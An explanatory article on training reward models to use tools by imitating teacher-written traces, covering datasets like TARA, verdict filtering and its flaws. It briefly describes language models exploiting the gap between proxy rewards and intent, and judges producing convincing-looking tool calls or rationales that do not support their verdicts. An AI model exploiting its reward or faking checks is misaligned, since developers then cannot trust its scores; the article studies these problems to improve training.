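# Training reward models to use tools by imitating example traces

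## What a reward model does and why it might need a tool

A reward model is a machine-learning model that scores or ranks a language model's answers, as people or a correctness check would. Developers use reward models to train chatbots and to pick the best of several candidate answers. A plain reward model can use only the text it is given and what it learned in training. Since 2023, researchers have also built reward models that call a tool, such as a calculator, search engine, code interpreter or translator, before they judge. Teaching a model to do this has mostly begun with imitation. A stronger model (the teacher) writes complete judgments, including the tool calls, and a smaller model (the student) trains on these records, or traces, until it produces similar ones.

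### Learning a score from comparisons

The raw material of a reward model is usually a set of preference pairs. Each pair holds a prompt, two answers to it, and a label saying which answer is better. Nobody supplies a score. The scores have to come out of the comparisons, and the usual route is a formula from statistics, the Bradley-Terry model, which Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, derives in a few lines. Suppose every answer has a hidden positive strength p, and answer i beats answer j with probability p_i / (p_i + p_j). Write each strength as e^r, where r can be any number, and the probability turns into σ(r_i − r_j). Here σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)) is the sigmoid function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Training looks for the parameters that make the observed labels as probable as possible. That amounts to minimising, on average over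 all pairs, the pairwise ranking loss:

loss = −log σ( r(x, better) − r(x, worse) )

where x is the prompt and r(x, y) is the score the model gives to answer y.

Suppose the model gives the better answer 2.0 and the worse one 0.5. The difference is 1.5, the sigmoid of 1.5 is about 0.82, and the loss is about 0.20. If the scores are swapped, the sigmoid drops to 0.18 and the loss rises to 1.70. The gradient, which sets how hard training pushes the two scores apart, is proportional to one minus the sigmoid, so training pushes about four and a half times as hard on the misranked pair. Adding 100 to both scores changes nothing because the loss depends only on their difference, so a single score means little without another to compare it with.

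A reward model is a language model with a small extra layer that turns its last internal state into one number, the score. Its best-known use is in reinforcement learning from human feedback. In OpenAI's 2022 InstructGPT recipe, developers first fine-tune a language model on roughly ten thousand example answers, then train a reward model on comparisons between answers (InstructGPT used about 33,000 prompts). The language model then answers a further set of prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and training shifts the language model toward those that scored well. Reward models can also be used at answering time in a method called best-of-N, where the language model writes N answers and the reward model picks one.

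In both uses, the reward model's mistakes affect whatever relies on its scores. Lambert describes the reward signal as at best a proxy for what developers want, and a language model under training will exploit the gap between the two. If a reward model gives high scores to well-presented but incorrect arithmetic, a language model trained on those scores for enough steps will produce it.

### Numbers and written verdicts

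*RRC* (2026) divides mainstream reward models into "discriminative" models, which output a score directly, and "generative" models, which produce their judgment as text. In the simplest generative model, as *GRAM* (2025) describes it, a language model reads the prompt and both answers, and its probability for the next token being "A" serves as the preference. A judge, in the sense relevant to tool use, writes out its reasoning and then states its verdict in text, either as a score or as the name of the better answer.

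A judge can list the steps of a proof or go through a set of instructions one at a time before giving a verdict. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) cites interpretability as another advantage, since a reader can see the reasons given for each judgment, though those reasons may not be the ones that produced the verdict.

Written reasoning does not remove the need for tools, however. *Incentivizing Agentic Reasoning in LLM Judges via Tool-Integrated Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) argues that judges restricted to text are still weak at tasks that need exact computation. In its opening example, the request is for a poem of at least 350 words. A text-only judge miscounts the poem at 392 words and passes it, while a judge that can run code counts 321 with one line of Python and fails it.

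### The grapes and the strawberries

*Tool-Augmented Reward Modeling* (Li, Chai and colleagues, 2023) introduced Themis, the first main attempt to train a reward model on tool-using traces. Li and colleagues built it at Zhejiang University and Baidu on Vicuna-7B, an open chat model with seven billion parameters. They argue that plain reward models are limited because they rely entirely on fixed weights. Such a model has no access to current events, may recall false facts, and does poorly at arithmetic and in languages that were rare in its training data. A bigger model might narrow some of these gaps, but no reward model can learn last week's weather in New York from older text. Li and colleagues also point out that human labellers use search engines and calculators themselves when a comparison is hard.

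In one of the paper's worked examples, Karlee has 100 grapes and three fifths as many strawberries. She gives each of two visiting friends a fifth of each fruit, and the task is to find how many pieces of fruit she has left. The answer being judged uses six equations. The first four correctly find 60 strawberries, 20 grapes and 12 strawberries for each friend, and 100 − (2 × 20) = 60 grapes remaining. The fifth equation is 60 − (2 × 12) = 34, which should be 36. The sixth adds 60 and 34 correctly, so the final answer is 94 pieces of fruit instead of 96.

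A plain reward model scored this answer 3.21, while Themis scored it −4.70. Li and colleagues judge the negative score more reasonable, though the 3.21 is a mistake only if the correct solution would have scored lower or barely higher. A plain reward model could plausibly make such a mistake because it reads the answer once and outputs a score, without writing out steps such as 60 − 24. The answer is also orderly, follows the right method, and gets five of its six equations right.

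Themis gets to its score in five stages, four of which are ordinary generated or returned text.

1. **Thought.** The model writes that it needs the calculator to verify the working and the final answer. This is also the stage at which it could decline to use a tool.
2. **Action.** It names the tool and supplies the arguments, in this case the six equations copied out of the answer.
3. **Observation.** The calculator runs and returns its finding: the calculations are incorrect, and 60 − (2 × 12) does not equal 34. This is the tool result.
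4. **Rationale.** The model weighs the tool result in a short passage and concludes that the working contains an error and the final answer is therefore wrong.
5. **Reward.** A small extra layer, like the one in a plain scoring model, reads everything so far and outputs −4.70.

Themis is therefore a hybrid. It writes out reasoning as a judge does but gives its verdict as a score, and Li and colleagues train it to produce that score using the same pairwise ranking loss as before.

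In this trace, the calculator found the error, and its output was already close to a verdict. The model chose to check the arithmetic, copied the equations correctly, and treated "incorrect" as a reason for a low score. These are modest skills that a model might well learn from examples. The score is right, but the rationale is not quite sound, because it describes the numbers of grapes and strawberries left as both wrong when the grape count is correct.

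The case isn't typical of arithmetic, since the plain Vicuna model already ranked at least 94% of the calculator pairs in the test set correctly. Li and colleagues also list slower processing among their limitations, because each call waits on a network and on the tool itself, and a reward model has to score many answers during a training run. A useful tool policy (the learned habit of when to call a tool, which one, and with what arguments) must therefore sometimes call no tool at all.

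### Three ways of training a model

Supervised fine-tuning is the most direct way to teach such a policy. Like pretraining, it trains the model to predict the next token, but on a chosen set of examples. Developers normally leave the prompt out of the loss so that the model learns to write only the response. When the example is a trace, the response includes the thought, the tool call and the rationale, and the model learns to predict each token in them.

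In rejection sampling, a model writes one or more attempts at each problem, a check discards the failures, and the remaining attempts become data for supervised fine-tuning. Xu and colleagues had Gemini-2.5-Flash, a Google model, write judgments with access to a code interpreter. They then applied a verdict filter, which keeps a trace only if its verdict matches the label on the preference pair. About 10,000 traces remained.

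In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own attempts instead of imitating example text. Each attempt gets a reward for how good it is, and training makes the better attempts more probable. The reward applies to the whole response, so the model can find a way of judging that no teacher showed it. But it can only learn this way if some of its attempts succeed. Xu and colleagues sample a group of judgments for every prompt and compare each one's reward with the group average. If every judgment is wrong, none scores above the average, so they leave that prompt out of the update.

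### Why demonstrations came first

Describing the calculator in the prompt can be enough for a large model. Developers favour small models as reward models because reward models have to run so often, but small models tend to handle tools badly when given only a description. *Don't Adapt Small Language Models for Tools (2025)* documents one common failure in models of up to about eight billion parameters, which is that when given a list of suitable tools, they call plausible-sounding tools that are not on it. In *Small agents should know what their tools do*, Kovalenko (2026) found that small open models also deleted things without asking, repeated actions they had already taken, and looked up information they already had.

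Fine-tuning on examples helped a great deal there. Kovalenko raised the success rate of Qwen3-4B, a four-billion-parameter model, from 53% to 99% on tasks like those in the training data. The rate rose from 52% to 81% on unfamiliar kinds of task with distracting extra tools, and from 74% to 83% in an online-shopping setting that the training did not cover. The gain was largest on tasks similar to the demonstrations, although the shopping tasks also had less room for improvement because their success rate started higher.

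The same idea was already circulating when Li and colleagues built Themis. Their traces follow ReAct, a 2022 format that alternates written reasoning with tool calls. According to *FireAct* (2023), the ReAct paper included a preliminary experiment in which a fine-tuned model with 62 billion parameters beat a prompted one with 540 billion at answering questions that need several lookups. *FireAct* then used a strong model to write varied traces and fine-tuned smaller models on them. Training a reward model to use tools is essentially the same process applied to a different task.

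None of these experiments involved judging answers, so they support the recipe for reward models only by analogy. The analogy seems reasonable, because the judge in the trace above makes the same kind of tool calls. Xu and colleagues give more direct support. They report that reinforcement learning applied straight to a base model often works poorly, because the model lacks the necessary reasoning and tool-use skills. One of their two remedies is to train the model on a teacher's traces first.

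A model's tool use can also improve without demonstrations. *Don't Adapt Small Language Models for Tools* gets sizeable improvements with no training, by renaming the tools to names already familiar to the model. Training on demonstrations carries a risk, because the model copies whatever they contain. Kovalenko found that stock refusals in widely used public collections of tool-use examples had taught a small model not to call tools. Its score on one part of a standard function-calling test fell from 88.0 to 31.4, and filtering out the refusals brought it back to 84.8.

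The method therefore depends heavily on the traces. Who writes them, and how much of the work do people still do? If developers keep every trace with the right verdict, how many of those verdicts were right by luck, or for partly false reasons like the miscounted grapes? Which parts of a trace should the student learn to reproduce, given that the tool will supply its own results later? A student could also learn to write convincing tool calls and then score the answer much as it would have without them, so it matters whether changing the tool result changes the verdict. Where does this method beat a plain reward model, and by how much? Finally, can a student move beyond its teacher's habits, or does reinforcement learning have to take over from the demonstrations, and could it have worked without them?

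*Correction: in the paragraph beginning "None of these experiments", the second sentence came out garbled. It should read: "The analogy seems reasonable, because the calls a judge makes are the same kind of calls."*

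## How the example traces are written

Li and colleagues trained Themis on their own dataset, TARA (Tool-Augmented Reward Dataset), which has 13,604 training items and 1,469 test items. Each item is a preference pair in which both answers come with a tool-using trace. The project's code repository, ernie-research's *Tool Augmented Reward Model* (2024), shows one item in full. The question is what day of the week 3 May 2004 was. The right answer is Monday and the wrong answer is Friday.

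The trace for the right answer starts with a one-line thought about needing to look up the day. A call to the calendar tool follows, with the date as its argument, and then the result, "Monday". The rationale is that the answer matches the result, and the score is 1.0. The trace for the wrong answer has the same thought, call and result, but its rationale is that Friday contradicts the calendar, and its score is −1.0. If every item follows this pattern, the training set contains 27,208 traces.

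Making an example trace takes five steps: obtaining a preference pair, planning a check, running the tool, writing the rationale and recording the verdict. Researchers have divided these steps among people, scripts and teacher models in several ways, and the division affects what the student can learn. For example, a student trained on checks from a script mostly learns to reproduce the script.

### Three jobs for GPT-4

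In TARA, the teacher is GPT-4, an OpenAI model, working as three separate agents. The first receives a question with its right answer and writes a wrong answer that should be hard to tell from the right one. The second, the tool caller, receives a question and a single answer, decides whether and how to check the answer, and writes the thought and the tool call. People then run the tool and record what it returns. The third agent reads the question, the answer, the call and the result, and writes the rationale.

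GPT-4 chooses the tool and its arguments, and people carry out the call, so the human work at this stage is mostly clerical. Human judgment comes in earlier, through the public datasets that supply most of the questions. For example, people wrote the maths solutions that TARA reuses and chose between the long answers in its web-search items.

For the weather and calendar questions, Li and colleagues used hand-written rules, not GPT-4, to generate the questions, answers and tool calls. The thought in the Monday trace is therefore probably a template with a date filled in. The weather and calendar questions make up 9% of the training items (1,228).

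### Seven tools and their sources

TARA covers seven tools. Its items fall into eight categories, because one group of questions needs the calendar and the weather tool in sequence.

| Category | Source of questions and right answers | Source of wrong answers | Training items | Test items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WikiSearch | Natural Questions | GPT-4 | 5,399 | 284 |
| Google Search | WebGPT comparisons | Same dataset | 3,932 | 134 |
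| Translator | MLQA | GPT-4 | 1,682 | 300 |
| Calculator | GSM8K | GPT-4 | 877 | 154 |
| Code | HumanEval and MBPP | A code model's failed attempts | 486 | 189 |
| Weather | Templates | Altered right answers | 476 | 158 |
| Calendar and weather | Templates | Altered right answers | 432 | 144 |
| Calendar | Templates | Altered right answers | 320 | 106 |

(The paper's own table gives 166 calendar test items, which would bring the test total to 1,529. The true figure is almost certainly 106. That restores the stated total, and one of the reported calendar accuracies, 63.21%, is exactly 67 out of 106.)

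Natural Questions is a collection of real Google queries, with annotations that point to Wikipedia pages. The WebGPT comparisons are pairs of long answers to open-ended questions, with human preferences between them. MLQA contains questions and answers in seven languages. GSM8K is a set of school maths word problems, and HumanEval and MBPP are sets of short programming tasks with tests.

The templates are simple. For the weather questions, Li and colleagues listed cities, dates in June 2023 and quantities such as temperature, humidity and wind speed, and a script ran through the combinations. ChatGPT supplied alternative wordings for the questions and answers. The calendar questions ask for the weekday of a date, the gap between two dates, or the date some number of days after another. The combined questions ask for the weather in a city a given number of days after a date, so the model must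 work out the date before looking up the weather.

The two kinds of search make up 69% of the training items but 28% of the test items. The three template categories make up 9% of the training items and 28% of the test items. An average over all test items therefore gives much more weight to template questions than the training data does.

### Wrong answers made to order

Most of the source datasets contain only right answers, so Li and colleagues had to create wrong ones. GPT-4 wrote them for the calculator, translator and WikiSearch items. The grape-and-strawberry solution, which has a single wrong subtraction, appears to be one of them.

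For the code items, StarCoderBase, an open code-writing model, generated solutions to the programming tasks, and those that failed the tests became the wrong answers. For the weather and calendar items, the wrong answers are slightly altered versions of the right ones. Only the Google Search items came with both a right and a wrong answer.

When GPT-4 writes the wrong answers and people write the right ones, a reward model can learn to tell them apart by differences in style, such as punctuation, and ignore the tool. Li and colleagues tried to prevent this by matching the punctuation, spacing and sentence structure of GPT-4's wrong answers to those of the right ones.

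A plain Vicuna reward model with no access to weather data ranked 86% of the weather test pairs correctly, where guessing would give 50%. Many of the wrong answers were therefore recognisable from the text alone. This suggests that some clues survived in the altered answers, although general knowledge of climate may explain part of the result, since some altered temperatures would be implausible for the city and season.

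*ToolPRMBench* (2026) uses a more controlled version of the same step. It concerns models that judge the actions of tool-using language models. A language model receives a correct interaction history, picks a step where a mistake is likely, and rewrites it with a type of error the researchers specify, such as calling the wrong tool or using the wrong parameters. The advantage is that the researchers know where each error is and what kind it is, but these errors may not resemble the ones models make without being asked to.

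### When the tool returns the label

In several TARA categories, the student checks answers with the same tool that produced the labels. For example, the weather tool supplied the right answers to the weather questions. When the student later calls it with the same city and date, the student gets the right answer back and only has to see whether the answer being judged matches it. The calendar works the same way.

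The code items are nearly as direct. A wrong answer is in the dataset because it failed the tests, and the items include those tests. Running them again in a code interpreter reproduces the failure that led to the label.

Together, the template and code categories account for 13% of the training items and 41% of the test items. They belong in the dataset, since a question about the weather in Beijing has a definite answer that a good reward model should look up. They also give the student straightforward practice in reading a tool result. But they teach a narrow skill, because the student never has to decide how much a result matters.

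The calculator can check somewhat less. It can show that 60 − 24 is not 34, but not that a solution subtracted where it should have divided, so a wrong solution with correct arithmetic would pass. The calculator call is easy to write because GSM8K solutions already mark each calculation with double angle brackets, and in the grape trace the model copied the marked equations into the calculator. An ordinary chatbot's answer has no such marks, so a student would have to find the calculations itself.

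Search results leave the most room for judgment. One of the paper's examples asks why people still vouch for supply-side economics, and the answer under review mostly defines the term. Themis searched for "What is Supply-Side economics?", found a matching definition, and wrote a rationale calling the answer's accuracy "unquestionable". The search confirmed the definition, but that has little bearing on whether the answer explains why people still support the theory. A human labeller comparing two such answers might care more about that explanation than about the definition.

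### Finding a verdict and justifying one

A teacher writing a rationale has to work out the verdict from the answer and the tool result, unless it is given the label, in which case it only has to justify that label.

Suppose the dataset mistakenly marks "Monday" as the wrong answer to the question about 3 May 2004. If the teacher has to reach its own verdict, the tool result will show "Monday" and the teacher will approve the answer. Its verdict then disagrees with the label, which signals a possible error. If the teacher is given the label "wrong" in advance, it has to justify that verdict and may criticize the wording or the format. Its verdict will match the label however poor the reason is, so comparing the two can't reveal the error.

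The same thing can happen when the label is correct. If a search returns nothing relevant, a teacher that knows the label can still write a confident rationale that cites the result. The student will have no label when it judges new answers, and it can learn from such a trace to cite tool results for conclusions they do not support.

Asking the teacher to justify a given verdict has the practical advantage of yielding a trace for every pair, including pairs the teacher would have judged wrongly. A teacher that has to find the verdict itself produces fewer usable traces on hard pairs, so the remaining examples are skewed towards easy ones. Researchers might reasonably accept some weaker rationales to cover the hard pairs, but they would then need another way to check that the reasoning is sound.

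The evidence suggests that TARA's teacher did not see the label. Li and colleagues list the question and answer, the tool calls and the tool results as what the rationale writer works from, but not the label. The Monday record from ernie-research fits this description. It has a second score next to each explanation, separate from the label. The label is stored as a number and the second score as text, as one would expect if a program had copied the second score from GPT-4's reply. There would be little reason to ask GPT-4 for a score it already had. Still, the record would look the same if the prompt had contained the label and asked for a score anyway.

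The uncertainty hardly matters for the calendar and weather items, where any competent teacher would reach the right verdict from the tool result. It matters more for the 9,331 search items in the training set, and reading the rationales would not settle it. In one of the paper's traces, written by Themis, the question is what the Chinese writing system is called and the answer is "Standard Mandarin". The search returns nothing, but Themis still rejects the answer, correctly explaining that Standard Mandarin is a spoken language. A teacher could have written the same rationale from memory, or because it already knew the answer was wrong.

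In *ToolPRMBench*, the teacher clearly has to find the verdict itself. Its prompt contains the interaction history, descriptions of the tools and two candidate actions, and states that one action is correct and the other incorrect, but not which is which. The teacher then writes two to six sentences of reasoning and names the action it judges correct. The traces contain no tool calls, so the setting is simpler than TARA's.

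### Ten thousand traces from Gemini

Xu and colleagues also had their teacher, Gemini-2.5-Flash, find the verdict itself. They gave it the prompt and the candidate answers but not the label, then used the label to remove traces with the wrong verdict, which left about 10,000. They call their judge TIR-Judge, and the version that starts from these traces TIR-Judge-Distill.

Here, Gemini writes the whole trace by itself. It reasons, writes code and reads the output, repeating these steps until it reaches a verdict. It can use one output to decide what to compute next, and nobody has to run a tool by hand. A trace can also cover several answers together, whereas each TARA trace covers only one. In an example from another version of the judge, trained without a teacher, a single script counts how often O appears in two letters to a friend and checks whether each letter is entirely in capitals.

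The full pool of about 26,000 preference pairs is a broader mix than TARA's, covering general helpfulness, reasoning, coding, safety and instruction following. Some pairs come from existing collections of human preferences. For others, Xu and colleagues had several open models from the Qwen and Gemma families answer maths, reasoning and instruction-following prompts, then used software to compare the answers with known solutions or check them against the stated constraints. The team also removed training prompts that shared eight consecutive words with any benchmark they planned to use.

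The wrong answers in this second group are therefore real failed attempts by a Qwen model to solve maths problems. Such an answer may contain a bad assumption, a skipped case or several errors at once, and no one designed it to resemble a correct solution. These answers seem closer to what a reward model has to score in use than correct solutions with one number changed.

Tool results can come close to determining the label here too. If a prompt asks for at least 40 uses of the letter O, a program counts them to produce the label, and the judge can write much the same program. To do so, it must identify the constraint, turn it into code and apply it to the right text, which requires much more than passing a city and a date to a weather service. On maths problems, tool results are further from determining the label, because the judge is never given the reference solution used to produce it.

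### Adding tools to checks that already exist

In *TATTOO*, Zou, Roy and colleagues (2025) present TaTToo, a process reward model for reasoning about tables, which scores each step of a solution separately. The training set has more than 60,000 examples, with a written check and a label for each step.

An error analysis shaped the design. Human experts sorted 500 wrong solutions that an existing process reward model had picked as the best of 32. The error was in retrieving the relevant part of the table in 47.7% of them, and in reasoning over the retrieved part in 34.3%. To find the average prominence of Congolese mountains at least 3,000 metres high, one solution retrieved the columns for country and elevation, which do not contain the prominence figures, and the reward model marked the step correct. In a separate test, Zou and colleagues replaced the part of the table that a solution had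 retrieved with a random part. The scores hardly changed, so they evidently depended little on whether the solution had the right cells.

Strong reasoning models, including DeepSeek-R1 and Claude Opus 4.1, write several solutions to each table question, and human annotators and language models remove the poor ones. Each step in the remaining solutions then receives a written check and a label of 1 or −1. For a step that retrieves cells, a language model judges whether they are relevant to the question. For a step that reasons over the table, Zou and colleagues put the correct cells at the start of the check so that the reward model doesn't have to find them in much earlier text. For a step that involves no table content, a language model judges the reasoning.

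Zou and colleagues add tool calls only in the last stage. Wherever a written check looks up a cell or does a calculation by hand, they replace that passage with a tool call and its output. Calculations become Python or SQL, and lookups become calls to software that reads tables. For example, a check that added up a column of episode ratings in prose would now contain a line of code and the sum.

This puts the tool calls where a careful checker would need them. It also reverses the order used in TARA and by Xu and colleagues, where the teacher gets the tool result before it reaches a verdict. In TaTToo, the written check and its verdict come first and the tool runs afterwards. If the original check added the ratings incorrectly and based its label on that sum, the correct Python output would sit inside a check with the wrong verdict. Unless someone noticed the conflict and revised the label,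 the student would train on an example whose verdict relies on a different sum from the one the tool returned.

Some of TaTToo's labels also have a weaker basis. TARA takes its labels from existing datasets, tests and the tools themselves, whereas TaTToo uses a language model to label retrieval steps and steps without table content. This may be unavoidable, since nobody publishes answer keys for the individual steps of a solution, but it means the student learns the labelling model's mistakes along with its style of checking.

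### Examples that need no tool

A reward model trained only on traces that use tools will tend to call a tool every time. Li and colleagues write that they train on data with and without tools so that the model learns when a call is worthwhile. But TARA contains few examples without tools. Its eight tool categories account for all 13,604 training items, and the cleaning rules discard traces that lack a relevant tool call. In one experiment the researchers also mixed in 50,000 comparisons from HH-RLHF, a collection of human preferences between chatbot answers, which is a more plausible source of cases that need no tool.

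This can teach the model to write that a tool is unnecessary and then call one anyway, as one of the paper's traces shows. On a question about the fight-or-flight response, Themis writes that the answer is well-established psychology and that it does not need a tool, then calls Google Search with an empty query. The search returns a dictionary entry for the word "none", probably because the software turned the empty query into that word.

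TaTToo mixes checks that use tools with checks that don't inside each example. Many solutions contain both steps that look something up and steps that only reason about what is already there. Zou and colleagues can replace part of a lookup step with a tool call, but many of the reasoning steps contain nothing to replace. A single trace can therefore contain both kinds of check, and the student can use a step's content to tell which one applies.

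Xu and colleagues discourage unnecessary tool calls through their mix of subjects and an explicit rule. Their pool includes safety and general-helpfulness prompts, for which running code is rarely useful. During reinforcement learning, a correct verdict on one of these prompts earns the full reward of 1 only if the judge called no tool, and 0.1 otherwise. The formula that defines the Gemini trace set also requires a reward of 1. If that is the same reward, the traces contain no tool calls on these subjects.

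The rule is easy to apply, but it depends on the prompt's subject rather than on whether the task needs a tool. A general-helpfulness prompt can include a word limit or a sum, and under this rule a judge that checks either one with code loses most of its reward.

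## What filtering by the final verdict rewards

Teachers write some bad traces, and a student trained on them will learn to write bad traces too. Reading ten thousand traces by hand takes a long time, so developers use automatic rules to choose which to keep. The simplest is the verdict filter, which keeps a trace if its final verdict matches the label. It takes almost no extra work when the preference pairs are already labeled. But it doesn't check how a trace reached its verdict, and a judge guessing between two answers will be right about half the time.

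### The rules each project used

Li and colleagues cleaned TARA by dropping traces that had an invalid format, more than three rounds of tool use, no relevant tool call, or tool results that caused parsing errors. They don't mention filtering by the final verdict. This matters less for Themis than it would for a judge, because Themis learns its score from the labels through the ranking loss. But if the rationale for the worse answer is wrongly favorable, Themis learns to write a favorable rationale and then give a low score.

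For TIR-Judge-Distill, Xu and colleagues describe a plain verdict filter, but their formula for it, which requires a reward of 1, may be stricter. The full reward in their reinforcement learning is

R = C × (0.1 + 0.9 × V)

where C is 1 for a right verdict and 0 for a wrong one, and V is 1 only if the format is valid, the code runs without errors and the trace makes no more than three tool calls. A trace with the right verdict and a crashed program would earn 0.1. If the formula refers to this reward, the filter removed such traces. Otherwise it kept them.

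TIR-Judge-Zero, the version with no teacher, learns from its own traces. After a first round of reinforcement learning, the model writes four traces for each prompt. Xu and colleagues select those with the right verdict, a valid format and error-free code, then keep one per prompt, preferring the shortest or the one with the fewest tool calls. They fine-tune the original model on these traces, run reinforcement learning again, and repeat the cycle.

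Developers of judges without tools use the same kind of filter. In *CompassJudger-2*, Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2025) had a large Qwen model write several judgments for each labelled pair and rejected those that disagreed with the label.

### An assumption from 2022

These filters follow a method that Zelikman, Wu and colleagues developed in *STaR* (2022) to teach a model to reason without a large set of human-written explanations. They gave GPT-J, an open six-billion-parameter model, a few worked examples and had it write reasoning and an answer for every training question. They kept the reasoning that ended in the right answer, fine-tuned the original model on it, and repeated the process with the improved model until accuracy stopped rising. When the model got a question wrong, they gave it the right answer as a hint, had it write reasoning that led to that answer, and removed the hint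 before training.

On CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday questions with five options each, the model scored 72.5%, close to the 73.0% of a fine-tuned model about thirty times its size.

Zelikman and colleagues state the filter's underlying assumption that reasoning that leads to a correct answer is better than reasoning that leads to an incorrect one. This is probably true on average, but they acknowledge in their conclusion that when chance performance is high, as in yes-or-no decisions, many poor rationales end in the right answer. They call filtering these out an open problem. A judge comparing two answers makes this kind of two-way decision.

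### How many unsound traces pass

A little arithmetic shows how large the problem could be. Suppose a share s of the teacher's traces are sound, meaning that their tool calls and reasoning support their verdicts. A sound trace has the right verdict with probability p, and an unsound one with probability q. The unsound share of the traces that pass the filter is then

(1 − s) × q / ( s × p + (1 − s) × q )

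If 60 of 100 traces are sound and 95% of those reach the right verdict, the filter keeps 57 and removes three. If half of the 40 unsound traces also reach the right verdict, it keeps 20 and removes 20. The student then trains on 77 traces, of which 20, or 26%, are unsound.

The result is worse on hard pairs, where a student most needs good examples. If only 20 traces in 100 are sound, 19 sound traces and 40 unsound ones pass, so 68% of the training examples for those pairs are unsound.

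Unsound traces can also do better than guessing. On TARA's weather pairs, a plain reward model scored 86%, so a judge that called a tool, ignored the result, and decided from the text alone could pass the filter just as often. The table shows how much the outcome depends on q, again starting from 60 sound traces and 40 unsound ones.

| Task | Chance that an unsound trace is right | Unsound share after filtering |
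|---|---|---|
| Choose between two answers, using a clue in the text | 86% | 38% |
| Choose between two answers, guessing | 50% | 26% |
| Choose the best of five answers, guessing | 20% | 12% |
| Give a whole number from 0 to 999, guessing | 0.1% | Under 0.1% |

The bottom row helps explain why the same filter works much better for models that solve problems. A solver working on the grapes and strawberries problem has to produce the number 96, and bad reasoning will rarely lead to it. A judge only has to say that the solution ending in 94 is wrong, which it can do by luck. Some of Xu and colleagues' prompts ask for the best of several answers, and fewer traces pass the filter by luck on those.

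Sampling several traces per prompt makes it more likely that at least one reaches the right verdict by luck. If the four traces that TIR-Judge-Zero samples were independent guesses, at least one would have the right verdict on 1 − (1/2)⁴, or 94%, of pairs. A model's attempts at the same prompt tend to repeat the same mistake, so the true figure for prompts beyond its ability would be lower. The filter would still pass a trace on many pairs that the model cannot judge.

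The preference for short traces could make this worse, since a guess usually takes fewer words than a check. In the worst case, every unsound trace is shorter than every sound one. With the numbers above, each attempt has a 20% chance of being both unsound and right, so 1 − 0.8⁴, or 59%, of prompts have at least one such attempt among the four. The rule would pick an unsound trace for all of those prompts, raising the unsound share from 26% to 59%. I expect the real effect to be smaller, because some unsound traces are long.

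### When the label is wrong

The filter also treats every label as correct. When a label is wrong, a sound trace usually picks the better answer, so it disagrees with the label and fails. With the same numbers as before, of every 100 traces on mislabelled pairs, only 3 sound ones pass, along with 20 unsound ones. So 87% of the traces that pass are unsound, and every trace that passes picks the worse answer.

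The filter still helps somewhat here. It keeps 77% of the traces on correctly labelled pairs but only 23% of those on mislabelled pairs, which reduces the mislabelled share from 10% of the traces to about 3%. A developer who skipped the filter and asked the teacher to justify every label would keep all the traces on mislabelled pairs.

Ten per cent may be optimistic for matters of taste. In *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) had three annotators compare each of 350 pairs of creative writing, and dropped the 143 pairs on which the annotators disagreed. Disagreement about a poem is not a labelling error, but one annotator's label for such a pair would be a poor test of reasoning. Many of Xu and colleagues' labels come from running tests or comparing an answer with a known solution, and these should be much more reliable.

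### Different traces, same verdict

A verdict filter can pass faulty traces along with sound ones. Take the solution about grapes and strawberries, whose only error is 60 − 24 = 34. A judge could run code to check 100 − 40, a step the solution got right, and reject the solution anyway. It could compute 60 − 24 correctly, mistake the 36 for the total number of pieces of fruit, and reject the solution because 36 is not 94. Or it could declare the solution wrong in its first sentence, then run a calculation that it never mentions again.

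Wang and colleagues give a real example from judges without tools. The prompt asks for adverts for a product called Tips, on the theme of playing your game in advance to relieve stress, with a "count limit 100". The first response goes over 100 characters and never names the product. The second stays under the limit and names it, but leaves out the idea of playing in advance. Human experts and two OpenAI models, o3 and o3-mini, preferred the second.

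o3's judgment included three of the experts' four reasons, among them the length limit and the missing name, while o3-mini's included none. o3-mini praised the second response for its emoji and for a heading that promised adverts under 100 characters, without checking their length. Filtering by the final verdict would keep both judgments, and a student model could learn from o3-mini's to rely on a heading instead of counting characters, a task that tools are meant to help with.

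### How often this happens

The 40% figure for unsound traces was only an illustration, but *Conditional Accuracy Profiles* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) provides a direct measurement for judges without tools. The study used pairs of answers in which one answer contained a single planted error, such as an invented fact or a missing condition. Seven language models judged the pairs and gave brief reasons. Another model checked 100 correct verdicts from each judge and found that the reasons missed the planted error in 78 of the 700 cases. A person reviewed those 78 and agreed on 68, about 10% of the total.

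That is well below 26%, but most pairs were easy, with most judges scoring above 90% on most measures. If sound traces reach the right verdict 95% of the time and unsound ones half the time, 10% unsound after the filter implies about 17% before it. By the same arithmetic, the unsound share should be larger on hard pairs. On pairs that at least one of the seven models had misjudged, the share of correct verdicts with a supporting rationale ranged from 92% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 44% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, which Xu and colleagues used as their teacher.

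I put little weight on the Gemini figure because its 95% interval runs from 11% to 78%, about what four successes in nine would give. The checking model was also sometimes too strict, and Gemini had no code interpreter in this test. I take the 10% as a reasonable estimate for easy pairs, and the hard-pair figures as a sign that the share can be much higher. Neither measures how often traces with tools are unsound. A clear tool result might prevent some bad reasoning, but the model could also misread it.

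Wang and colleagues found that, across 19 recent models, even the best judges recovered only about 40% of the reasons that human experts gave. A judge can miss an expert's reason and still have a good one of its own, so this does not mean that 60% of the reasoning was unsound.

### Imitating the survivors is a form of reward maximisation

Filtering traces and imitating the survivors is closely related to reinforcement learning with a reward of 1 for a right verdict and 0 for a wrong one. Let π(t) be the probability that the model writes trace t, and R(t) the reward for that trace. The average reward is

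J = Σ π(t) R(t)

where the sum runs over all possible traces. Training increases J by following its gradient, the direction in which changes to the model's weights raise J fastest. Since the gradient of π(t) equals π(t) times the gradient of log π(t),

∇J = Σ π(t) R(t) ∇log π(t)

This is an average over the traces the model writes, so a sample is enough to estimate it. Traces with a wrong verdict have R(t) = 0 and add nothing to the average, while each trace with a right verdict contributes ∇log π(t), the direction that makes that trace more probable. Supervised fine-tuning on the traces with right verdicts follows the same direction.

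Zelikman and colleagues give this derivation and call their method an approximation to reinforcement learning, partly because they take many training steps on one batch of traces. The approximation is looser when a teacher writes the traces. A student trained on the Gemini traces that pass the filter comes to judge more like Gemini does when Gemini gets the verdict right, even if the student could not have produced those traces itself.

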